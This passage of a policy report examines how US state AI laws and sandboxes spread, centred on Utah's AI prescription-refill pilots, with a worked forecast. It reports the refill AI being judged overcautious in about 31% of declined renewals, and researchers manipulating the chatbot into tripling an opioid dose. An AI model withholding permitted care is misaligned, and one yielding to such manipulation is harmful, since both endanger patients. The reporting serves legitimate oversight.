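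Freeway rides were still paused on November 20 (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*), though Waymo kept testing on freeways with operators behind the wheel. In California, the ban lasts until Waymo satisfies the DMV that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. After the May pause, Waymo's filing gives June 25 as the start of its return to freeways, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, was still describing the restart on July 29. That suggests up to ten weeks for a software fix and a gradual return. The November ban should last longer, because Waymo now has to convince the DMV after its previous fix did not work. An even chance of public freeway rides in California by the end of March 2027 seems reasonable.

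The order in which Waymo resumes rides will help show why it paused nationally. If it restarts in Phoenix, Miami or Austin while California's ban is still in force, the pause was mostly a safety check. If it waits for approval from California's DMV before restarting anywhere, California is in effect deciding for all four states. The first outcome is somewhat more likely, at perhaps 60%, because Waymo doesn't need anyone's approval to restart in Arizona or Florida.

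### Three frontier laws and one model

Frontier models come closer to Bradford's idea of a product that is costly to split. A developer spends months and very large sums training a model, then offers the same one to all its customers. State frontier laws also mostly regulate the developer's own conduct, for example by requiring it to publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities. A framework published online to comply with California's law is available to people in every state.

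New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the text of California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it.

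| Clause | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Publish it and follow it |
| Reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
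| Who receives the report | State emergency services office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Staff who report dangers | Protected by the act | Left to general labour law |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which the other two laws do not. This requirement is the most likely to change developers' behavior, because an auditor has to examine what the company actually does and will reach the same conclusions whichever state required the audit.

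No single state has the strictest version of every clause. A developer that serves all three states needs an incident team that can meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, an auditor for Illinois and staff protections for California. California gives it longer to report than New York does, but it will already have written the report by the third day. Forecasters should therefore look for the strictest version of each clause rather than expect one state's entire law to become the national standard.

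In the earlier example, leaving Illinois was the cheapest choice because the state has under 4% of the population. Frontier developers have more to lose by leaving because they are larger. If its revenue followed population, a developer that just reached California's $500 million threshold would earn about $18 million a year in Illinois, far more than a hypothetical audit cost of $2 million. Small states can therefore set national practice when a duty is cheap compared with the company's revenue and the company can't do it for one state alone.

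It is less clear how much these laws have changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required one, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. Much of the apparent California effect is therefore a voluntary practice or a Brussels effect that California made enforceable. Josephson expected the California and Brussels effects to reinforce each other.

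Enforcement could also weaken the frameworks. SB 53 allows fines when a large developer breaks its own published framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. If developers follow that advice, they will publish the weaker promises nationwide, and one state's strict rule will have lowered the standard in other states as well.

### Features withheld only in Illinois and Texas

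Biometric privacy laws, which cover data such as fingerprints and face geometry, have mostly had the opposite result. Illinois's 2008 act requires written consent before a company collects this data and lets individuals sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. A 2009 Texas law also requires consent. Only the attorney general can sue under it, but penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

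In January 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app became popular for a feature that matched a user's selfie to a face in a painting. Google offered the feature across most of the country but not in Illinois or Texas. It was available in Washington, whose 2017 biometric law excludes data generated from photographs. So Google withheld the feature only where it faced real liability. Meta did something similar in May 2022, when it switched off some face filters on Facebook and Instagram in Illinois and Texas, a few months after the Texas attorney general sued the company over face recognition.

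The cost comparison favored withholding the feature in Illinois and Texas, although market size alone would have favored one version for everyone, since the two states together have about 13% of the population, slightly more than California. A free novelty feature earns little, so withholding it costs almost nothing, and location data makes it cheap to switch off in two states. The expected penalty for offering it is also large. If a million people in Illinois used the feature without valid consent, damages of $1,000 each would come to $1 billion, and even a 1% chance of that is an expected cost of $10 million.

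The same Illinois act has changed products nationally. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois class action over its use of face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photographs. In November 2021 it shut the system down for all users and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The company cited wider public concern and uncertain regulation, so Illinois was only part of the reason. Clearview AI, which sells face searches based on photographs from the web, settled an Illinois suit in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide. A settlement can therefore extend a state's rule to the whole country even when the company would have preferred to apply it only in that state.

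Slingshot AI's decision to block Ash only in Illinois is more like the selfie feature case than the Facebook tagging case. An app's maker can easily switch off a whole product or an optional feature by location, but a company with a single database of faces finds it harder to remove the people from one state. Companies may withhold products even from a very large market. In 2024 Meta declined to offer its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because it found the rules there unpredictable.

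### When the strict state gives way

In testimony to Congress, Adam Thierer of R Street argued that one or two large states were imposing their AI standards on the whole country, so states that wanted lighter rules could no longer try them (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He cited a paper by Evangelos Razis and James Cooper, who concluded that the California effect "appears alive and well" in AI regulation. He also warned of a confusing patchwork of state rules.

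Those two complaints conflict, because companies that follow California's rules everywhere face one demanding set of rules rather than a patchwork. Each complaint can be true of different laws, but Thierer's evidence is mostly counts of bills and statements by governors, which do not show what companies did. The cases above suggest that he is closer to right about California's national influence for duties on frontier developers than for rules on consumer features that companies can switch off in one state.

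Thierer also quoted Colorado's governor, who wanted Congress to override his own state's AI law. But Colorado is a poor example of one state setting the rules for others, since its legislature backed down before any company had to comply. Strict states often soften their rules under pressure, and this is the main alternative to companies adopting one state's rule nationwide. New York cut its fines by 90% and dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models before the RAISE Act applied to anyone. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation of the state's biometric act, in a case where the restaurant chain White Castle estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion. The next year, sixteen years after passing the act, the legislature amended it so that repeated scans of the same person count as one violation.

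A legislature is most likely to back down from a law that imposes costs on local employers, hospitals and lenders, whose leaders vote in the state and can explain those costs to their representatives. Colorado's 2024 act put duties on all three groups, and the governor supported them. California's SB 53 imposes costs on only a few very large developers, several of which had already done most of what it requires, so fewer people in the state have a reason to campaign against it.

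A company is more likely to apply one state's rule everywhere when the state is large, the rule costs little to follow, and complying in that state alone is difficult. This also becomes more likely as other states copy the rule, because each copy increases the share of the market the company would lose by leaving those states. If the law survives but the product is easy to switch off by location, the company will most likely switch it off in that state and keep offering it elsewhere.

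These cases give rough starting estimates for a large company facing a rule that does take effect:

| Kind of rule | Chance that the company applies it in every state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents or audits for a frontier developer | 90% | Judgement: one model, one set of staff, low cost |
| A regulator's finding that a vehicle is dangerous | 75% | Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in November 2026 both stopped nationally |
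| A consent rule or ban aimed at a consumer feature | 33% | Facebook's tagging changed everywhere; the selfie feature, Meta's filters and Ash changed only in strict states |
| Notices and appeals for people affected by automated decisions | 25% | Judgement: a lender already knows each applicant's address |

The 75% and 33% come from the rule of succession, applied to two and four cases. They are only starting points, because well-known cases are not a random sample and journalists are more likely to notice a national shutdown than a company changing a setting for one state. A forecaster should raise the 33% if California is the strict state, and lower it if the feature is free and optional.

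## Where risky uses start, and how far companies can choose their state

Google could offer its selfie feature in every state except two strict ones. But a company whose AI prescribes drugs has to start wherever it can get permission, because almost every state reserves prescribing for licensed people. Critics call this forum shopping, a phrase people use for three different practices that give companies very different amounts of freedom.

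### Launching, incorporating and serving from across a border

A company can launch in the state that grants a licence most easily, but if the law depends on where the user is, the licence covers only users in that state. *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions* reports that Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, checks that patients are physically in the state. Utah has about 1% of the American population, so the permission is worth little in sales and is mainly useful as a working example to show the next regulator.

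Incorporating in another state is useful to a company when the obstacle is a rule about who may own it. Courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to relations among its owners and directors, wherever it operates, but not to its dealings with customers. Arizona allows law firms to have outside investors, but a lawyer who advises Californians still has to follow California's rules.

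Serving residents of a strict state from a permissive one usually breaks the strict state's law, so it works only if the strict state can't enforce that law against the provider. Shield laws made this possible on a large scale for abortion pills. No state appears to have passed a similar law for AI companies, and a company that wants hospital contracts or app-store listings has too much to lose by openly defying a state. Anonymous operators and people who download open models have less to lose. When the law depends on the user's location, a company can choose where to start and how to organise itself, but not which state's rules protect its customers.

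### Utah's AI prescription refills

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a sandbox, a programme of supervised trials. For each trial, the office signs an agreement that sets aside particular state rules for one company. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, and each trial lasts up to 12 months with at most two one-year extensions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office has used this power to let school districts introduce ElizaChat, a mental health app, in phases.

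Doctronic already ran a free medical chatbot nationwide. Its Utah system can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle and looks up the prescription in a national database. Then it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If nothing looks wrong it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, and otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how doctors' checks shrink as the trial goes on:

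| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Doctronic must also file monthly reports, tell patients they are dealing with AI and give them a way to complain to the state. Patients keep their right to sue. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

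Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. A first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and a second doctor reviewed the rest. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious in about 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal.

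The method behind the 97% figure favors the AI, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned and might have objected to some of the 655 that the first had passed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. A widely repeated earlier figure, that the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, is even weaker evidence. A state spokesperson cited it from company data in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). It appears to come from a study of 500 urgent-care visits by Doctronic's own staff, which tested treatment plans for new complaints rather than decisions about whether a patient should stay on a drug such as a blood thinner.

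In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and recommended suspending it immediately. It argued that every refill requires somebody to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that doctors were still approving every renewal, and describes the board's role as advisory. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the list of eligible drugs but become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

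Security is another worry. According to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, researchers got Doctronic's system to triple a patient's opioid dose within weeks of the launch. The refill programme excludes opioids, so this shows that people can manipulate the chatbot, not that they can get opioids through the programme. About three months into the programme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

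The Food and Drug Administration has not intervened in Doctronic's refill service in Utah. The agency told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for authorisation. The company regards refills as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Utah puts a licensed doctor's name on every refill, and its agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. A stricter FDA could therefore end the service in every state at once. A proposed federal law, the Healthy Technology Act, would allow AI to prescribe only where a state also authorises it, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, so the rules would still vary by state if Congress passed it.

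Utah has meanwhile gone further, moving in about nine months from letting AI renew a doctor's prescriptions to letting it write first ones. In April it approved Legion Health's AI for renewing psychiatric drugs. The government estimates that up to 500,000 people in the state lack adequate mental health care. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three pilots that Utah added in October: one for refills, one for pelvic floor therapy, and one in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

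Nolla's limits are tighter than Doctronic's were. Its AI can prescribe only creams and gels, to adults with mild or moderate acne. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. Review can loosen only if the AI agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and misses no safety stops over hundreds of cases. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes that the October pilots could all eventually run without human review. The state has also signed agreements with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, in addition to start-ups, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

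Doctronic's current legal status is unclear. The state's FAQ says its term runs from October 2025 to October 2026 and that any continuation needs a new decision. The medical board dates the agreement to January 6, 2026, which would mean the 12 months end in January 2027. The FAQ, which the office updated after the October approvals, still describes Doctronic as a current pilot but mentions no extension. A forecaster should check the signed agreement before assuming that the service will exist in the spring.

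### Texas and the other states with sandboxes

Texas created its sandbox in HB 149, the AI law that took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it, and a participant also needs approval from any agency that regulates its field. Tests can last 36 months, while Utah allows 12 before an extension. Participants report every quarter, and the attorney general can't punish them for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. The law's own bans, such as the one on intentional discrimination, still apply.

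There appears to be no public report of a Texas participant whose AI prescribes drugs. The law firm Hooper Lundy says Texas, Arizona and Delaware have active sandboxes in which authority over clinical AI remains unsettled. Wyoming also waives rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. So several states have a legal way to waive rules, but only Utah is known to have used one for prescribing.

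Bills in Iowa and Idaho would instead license AI medical services permanently. According to PYMNTS, they cover systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, and they require audits. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. As ride-hailing showed, template bills can spread faster than evidence about their effects.

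### AI law firms in Arizona

American legal ethics rules traditionally bar nonlawyers from owning any share of a law firm, which keeps out technology companies and their investors. Utah began to relax the rule in 2020 with a legal-services sandbox, which it later narrowed. Arizona's supreme court abolished the rule effective January 2021 and now licenses firms with outside owners as "alternative business structures".

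LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, got one of Arizona's early licences, and KPMG got one in February 2025. That September, Eudia, an AI company in Palo Alto, used the same route to open Eudia Counsel, a firm that combines its software with lawyers and sells to large companies. Arizona offered Eudia a form of ownership that California did not. It had no special attraction as a market, since Eudia's customers are corporate legal departments around the country.

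An applicant has to identify its owners, name a compliance lawyer and satisfy a committee that reports to the court. The court can discipline the firm or take away its licence. This supervision covers ownership and professional conduct but doesn't include testing the AI, and it has no equivalent to Utah's review of 250 patients.

Florida's supreme court declined to allow outside ownership of law firms in 2022, and the American Bar Association reaffirmed its opposition the same year. California went further in 2025 with a law that restricts its lawyers from sharing fees with firms like Arizona's. Although California can't abolish an Arizona firm, it can reduce the advantage of incorporating there by regulating the Californians who do business with the firm. An Arizona firm that wants work in other states therefore often needs local partners or a way of charging that avoids sharing fees.

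### AI-led charter schools

A charter school receives public money but operates outside the ordinary school district, under a contract with an authorising body. Unbound Academy applied for charters in several states with a model taken from the private Alpha School chain. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic subjects with adaptive software, and adults act as guides instead of teaching lessons.

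Regulators in Arkansas, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah turned down applications based on this model. Pennsylvania's education department considered it untested and was not satisfied that it matched state standards. The Arizona State Board for Charter Schools approved it four to three in December 2024, and the online school opened in August 2025. The board monitors finances and academic results. It can revoke a charter, but charters normally run for 15 years, whereas Utah can cancel Doctronic's agreement almost immediately.

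Utah, the most welcoming state for AI prescribing, rejected the AI-led school, so a state's reputation for friendliness to technology is a weak guide to what a particular board will decide. Texas refused a charter, although Alpha runs a private school in Austin, which needs no such approval. The refusal kept public money from this type of school, but families could still pay to attend.

| Use | Where it started | Who refused or objected | Oversight that came with approval |
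|---|---|---|---|
| AI prescription refills | Utah, around January 2026 | Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend it | Phased review by doctors, monthly reports, cancellation at will |
| AI company's law firm | Arizona, 2025 | Florida and California reject the ownership model | Compliance lawyer, court discipline; no test of the AI |
| AI-led charter school | Arizona, approved 2024 | Arkansas, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Utah | Reviews of finances and results under a long charter |

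### Why frontier models differ

A frontier developer releases a general-purpose model to the whole country on the same day, so there is no particular reason to expect the first harm in a permissive state. More than 40 million people worldwide use ChatGPT every day for questions about health, PYMNTS reports, and Americans can do so from any state. Doctronic's chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations, by the company's own count, before any state let it renew a prescription. It gave advice nationwide from the start, and only prescription renewal, which requires a licence, began in Utah.

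For a national release, the chance that the first serious harm occurs in a given state is roughly that state's share of use. California accounts for about a quarter of American use of Claude, which suggests about a 25% chance that it would be first. Arizona and Utah together have a little over 3% of the population, so their combined chance would be about 3% if use tracks population. In early 2024 a 14-year-old in Orlando died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother brought one of the first lawsuits over such a death. The company was based in California, and Florida officials had not invited it to the state.

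For some harms, even the user's location is a poor guide to where the damage occurs. A person in one state, or abroad, could use a model to attack a hospital's computers in another state. A forecaster should therefore ask first whether a use needs local permission, licences or machines. If it needs none of these, state rules barely affect where risky use starts, though they may change what the developer must report afterwards.

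### What predicts the first state

For uses that do need permission, five features of a state seem likely to matter. The table shows how the three cases above and Arizona's driverless cars score on each.

| Feature | Driverless cars, Arizona | AI refills, Utah | AI law firm, Arizona | AI-led school, Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express legal permission | Yes, 2015 order | Yes, signed agreement | Yes, licence | Yes, charter |
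| A single decision-maker | Yes, the governor | Nearly: two bodies in one department | Yes, the supreme court | Yes, one board |
| No city veto in practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from lawsuits | No | No | No | No |
| Good market fit | Yes | Partly: a shortage of doctors, but few people | No | Yes |

Express permission is present in every case, but partly because nobody can openly run a forbidden service without it. The more informative pattern is that in each case a single body or department could approve the product without the legislature voting on it. In New York, by contrast, the governor wanted driverless taxis outside New York City but failed because she needed legislators to agree.

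Protection from lawsuits scored zero. Utah waives state penalties for particular rules, but patients can still sue, and participants must have insurance or set money aside. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says that courts have not yet worked out who is liable for mistakes by a system like Doctronic's. The company went ahead anyway and bought malpractice insurance for its AI. Liability may matter more for products that can injure many people at once.

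Whether cities can veto a deployment doesn't help distinguish these cases, because cities have little say over medicine, law or charter schools in any state. That factor belongs in forecasts about vehicles, drones and buildings.

Market fit only partly predicts where a company will launch first. Texas has about nine times Utah's population, its own sandbox and a shortage of doctors in many rural counties, yet Doctronic chose Utah. Timing explains much of this. Utah's office had been running since 2024, while the Texas sandbox opened only in January 2026, about when Doctronic went live. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company picked Utah partly because its sandbox was the most mature. Having an office that has already approved something similar is a sixth feature, and it probably deserves as much weight as any of the five.

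Nobody tracks the companies that looked for a friendly state and gave up, so the scores can rank states but can't supply a probability on their own. A reasonable estimate is a 65% chance that the next clinical use of AI that needs a waiver will start in Utah. Every publicly known AI prescribing pilot so far is there, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 new proposals. The estimate isn't higher because Texas, Wyoming and Arizona now have their own programmes, and a company waiting behind 40 others in Utah may try one of them.

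### Does competition lower safeguards?

States may compete for new industries by loosening their rules. A state that hosts a new industry gains jobs and attention, but a company can go elsewhere if the state asks for too much, so each state has a reason to ask for slightly less than its neighbours. The usual example is Uber's move to Arizona, where one of its test cars later killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Eric Bressman, who led the study of lapsed telemedicine waivers, calls Utah's sandbox a flawed playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He thinks the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch, and told the Associated Press that officials were mostly accepting the company's word.

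Supporters of sandboxes reply that nobody can know whether a new service is safe until someone tries it, and that a supervised trial in one small state is a low-risk way to find out. Other states can then copy what worked. Utah publishes its agreements and some results, and its AI office reports to the legislature each year.

Only people in Utah can get Doctronic's refills, so the officials who approve the service answer to the patients it might injure. Officials who license a company to serve people in other states lack that reason for care. Arizona should therefore have a stronger incentive to undercut other states when it licenses law firms that incorporate there than Utah has when it approves refills, and Arizona's licence does require less evidence about the AI.

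Utah's own conditions have become stricter since the launch:

| Condition | At launch | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving phase one | After 250 patients in total | After 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, with the office's approval |
| Drugs covered | About 190 | Two removed: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate |
| Checks on the company's data | Company's own reports | Outside validation begun |
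| Medical board | Learned of the pilot after launch | Working group comments on proposals |

This counts against a simple race to the bottom. It also fits a less reassuring explanation, that the state asked for too little at first and corrected itself because doctors and journalists complained. A state with a less vocal medical board might not have done so. On November 24, 2026, the office also posted a draft law for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes: systems that only assist, systems that act under a written protocol before a clinician looks, and systems that diagnose or prescribe without meaningful review. Other legislatures have to decide about the last two, and this draft, unlike the Cicero template, would give them a text written after a trial.

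The trials produce less evidence than their supporters suggest. If none of *n* patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 1.2% for the 250 patients in Doctronic's original phase one, and 0.24%, or about one in 417, for all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. If a wrongly renewed drug seriously hurts one patient in 10,000, Utah would need around 30,000 patients to have a good chance of noticing. The pilot can show whether the AI agrees with doctors, but it has no comparison group and is far too small to show whether patients end up better or worse off.

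Harms may also go unreported. Doctronic must tell the state about adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds internally three weeks after a renewal will go to an emergency room and may never tell the chatbot. Public databases don't fill the gap. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for the pilot, *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* (2026), but it is based on press coverage of doctors' worries and does not count injuries.

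Three kinds of data would help to tell the two accounts apart:

| Data | If competition is lowering safeguards | If trials are informing other states |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the next state to approve AI refills | Fewer reviewed cases than Utah requires, and terms kept private | Utah's terms, or changes that its results justify |
| Incident reports | Each state defines incidents differently, or stops collecting them | Several states publish rates per 1,000 refills on one definition |
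| What happens after a serious injury | The company moves and other states carry on as before | Several states change the same rule within months |

The first row will probably fill up soonest. If Idaho or Iowa licenses AI prescribers in 2027 without requiring doctors to check each decision for a period, that would be the clearest sign so far of states undercutting one another. Incident data will take longer. Doctronic must give Utah a final report on injuries, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the agreement's end, and other states could ask for the same information before letting the company in.

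## A worked forecast, step by step

Prescription renewal by AI is a good test case because it needs a state's permission, and so far only Utah is known to have given it. The question is how many states, as of December 31, 2028, will both allow an AI to renew prescriptions without a clinician approving each one and have an AI doing so. The forecast starts in early December 2026, so it covers about two years.

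### Wording the question

Two people who resolve a forecast question separately should reach the same answer. The wording "without a clinician approving each one" would not guarantee that, even in Utah. Every refill there carries a licensed physician's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the physician can approve it directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the AI. A strict reader could treat the protocol as approval of every refill. This forecast therefore counts a state if the AI sends renewals to pharmacies before any clinician has looked at them individually. Later checks, such as Utah's monthly samples, don't disqualify a state.

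The forecaster needs to decide borderline cases in advance. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its AI, which talks to patients and adjusts their doses within limits their clinician sets. Adjusting a dose is not renewing a prescription, so UpDoc's AI doesn't count unless it also renews prescriptions. An AI that breaks state law by renewing prescriptions doesn't count either.

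The resolution source is the state's signed agreement or licence, together with a regulator's report of at least one such renewal in December 2028. Utah publishes its agreements, and companies there report monthly, so March 31, 2029 is a sensible resolution date.

No state appears to count yet. Utah has three refill pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, and each begins with a doctor reviewing every refill the AI recommends. In July the Associated Press reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. No one has publicly announced that any of the three has done so.

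### Sorting the states by rule

A quick first pass sorts the states into four groups, with an assumed number in each. A more careful forecast would have a lawyer read all fifty medical practice acts.

| Group | States | What puts a state there |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 3 | An agency can waive rules for AI (Utah, Texas, Wyoming) |
| Silent | 27 | No law on AI prescribing, so ordinary licensing law applies |
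| Clinician required | 15 | A recent law reserves some health decisions for humans |
| Banned | 5 | A law rules out AI prescribing and no agency can waive it |

Ten of the fifteen states in the third group are there because of real laws. Seven restrict AI therapy, and Manatt Health lists the other three, Alabama, Georgia and Minnesota, among the states where insurers may not deny coverage using AI alone. The remaining five states are placeholders. The whole banned group is also made up of placeholders, because no state appears to have banned AI refills by name.

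These laws are imperfect guides. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that Georgia lets insurers automate much of treatment approval and requires a licensed provider to sign off only on denials. Renewing a prescription is closer to an approval than to a denial, so Georgia may be more open to AI refills than its group suggests. The label "silent" is also misleading. Quarles points out that most state practice acts assume a licensed human writes the prescription, so a silent state usually still forbids AI refills until the rule is changed or waived.

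### From yearly chances to a number of states

Each group needs a yearly launch chance, and the earlier cases supply rough values.

| Group | Yearly launch chance | Reason for the value | Chance by end of 2028 | Expected states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted (3) | 50% | Between ride-hailing's 40% and the 66% for robotaxis in large permissive markets | 75% | 2.25 |
| Silent (27) | 15% | Between the 10% for robotaxis in permissive states and the 20% for tools sold to hospitals | 27.75% | 7.49 |
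| Clinician required (15) | 5% | States legalised driverless deployment at 4–7% a year | 9.75% | 1.46 |
| Banned (5) | 1% | Judgement, in line with the 2% given to robotaxis in New York City | 1.99% | 0.10 |

If a service has a 50% chance of launching in a state each year, the chance of no launch in two years is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which leaves a 75% chance of a launch. The two yearly chances can't be added to get 100%, because the second applies only to states where the service has not yet started. For a yearly chance *h*, the chance of a launch within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

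Multiplying each chance by the number of states and adding the results gives 11.3 states. This is an average over the ways the next two years could go.

### Adding a federal law

Suppose Congress passed a law that opened all fifty states to AI refills at once, and each state then had a 50% chance of a launch each year. The expected number of states with a launch within two years would be 50 × 0.75, or 37.5. If the law has a 15% chance of passing, the weighted average is 0.85 × 11.3 + 0.15 × 37.5, or about 15.2 states.

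If each state's outcome were independent of the others, the count would have a 90% chance of falling between about 7 and 16 without the federal law, and between about 32 and 43 with it. The average, fifteen, is near the top of the first range and far below the second. A company that hired staff to serve fifteen states would probably have too many or far too few. A published forecast like this should give both scenarios and their weights, with the average as a summary.

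### Which inputs matter most

Halving and doubling each assumption in turn shows where better evidence would change the answer. The starting point is 15.2 states.

| Input | First value | Average if halved | Average if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance in silent states | 15% | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| Chance of the federal law | 15% | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Yearly chance under the federal law | 50% | 12.9 | 17.1 |
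| Yearly chance where a clinician is required | 5% | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Yearly chance in permitted states | 50% | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| Yearly chance in banned states | 1% | 15.2 | 15.3 |

The 15% chance for silent states matters most because it applies to 27 states. How the states are sorted matters less, since moving five from silent to clinician required lowers the average by only about 0.8. A week spent reading statutes to place doubtful states would therefore be less useful than a day spent checking the 15%.

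### Correcting the two weakest inputs

The two most influential inputs are also the least well supported. The 15% for silent states started from the robotaxi rate of 10%, but that rate came from states that already allowed the service. A silent state must first give permission, and the record for 2026 suggests that few will. Manatt Health counted more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of the year, and 29 of them, about one in ten, became law. Seven states considered bills to create AI sandboxes. Only Connecticut's passed, and it only requires a plan for a sandbox by January 1, 2028. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have set up a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice and given AI services provisional two-year licences, but both legislatures adjourned without passing them.

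The 15% chance of a federal law has a similar flaw. It matches the earlier estimate for Congress displacing state laws on frontier models, but the estimate for overriding state rules on chatbots or automated decisions was only 2%. If Quarles is right that each state must also give permission, the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) would not by itself open any state to AI prescribing. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of autonomous prescribing, instead describes authorisation by either the state or the FDA as enough. Using 2% instead of 15% cuts the first-pass average from 15.2 to 11.8.

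The first pass also left out the end of full review, when doctors stop approving every refill in advance. A company may not reach that step even two years after it launches in a state. Doctronic launched in Utah in January 2026, and doctors there apparently still approve every refill. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the state's approval before doctors stop checking in advance. A second pass therefore uses three steps: permission, launch and the end of full review.

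| Group | States | Launched by end of 2028 | Past full review by then | Chance per state | Expected states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 1 | Already | 65% | 65% | 0.65 |
| Texas, Wyoming, Arizona | 3 | 64% | One third | 21% | 0.64 |
| Other states with general sandboxes | 7 | 19% | One third | 6% | 0.44 |
| All the rest | 39 | 4% | One third | 1.3% | 0.51 |

The total is about 2.2 states, a fifth of the first pass's 11.3.

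Utah's 65% is a judgement. Doctronic alone probably wouldn't be enough, because even with both extensions its agreement would end in October 2028 by the state's dating, two months before the question resolves. By the medical board's later start date, it would last just long enough. Legion's agreement, signed in spring 2026, could run until spring 2029, and August AI's could run until autumn 2029. Utah could also replace the pilots with a permanent law, since it has already drafted one for the 2027 session.

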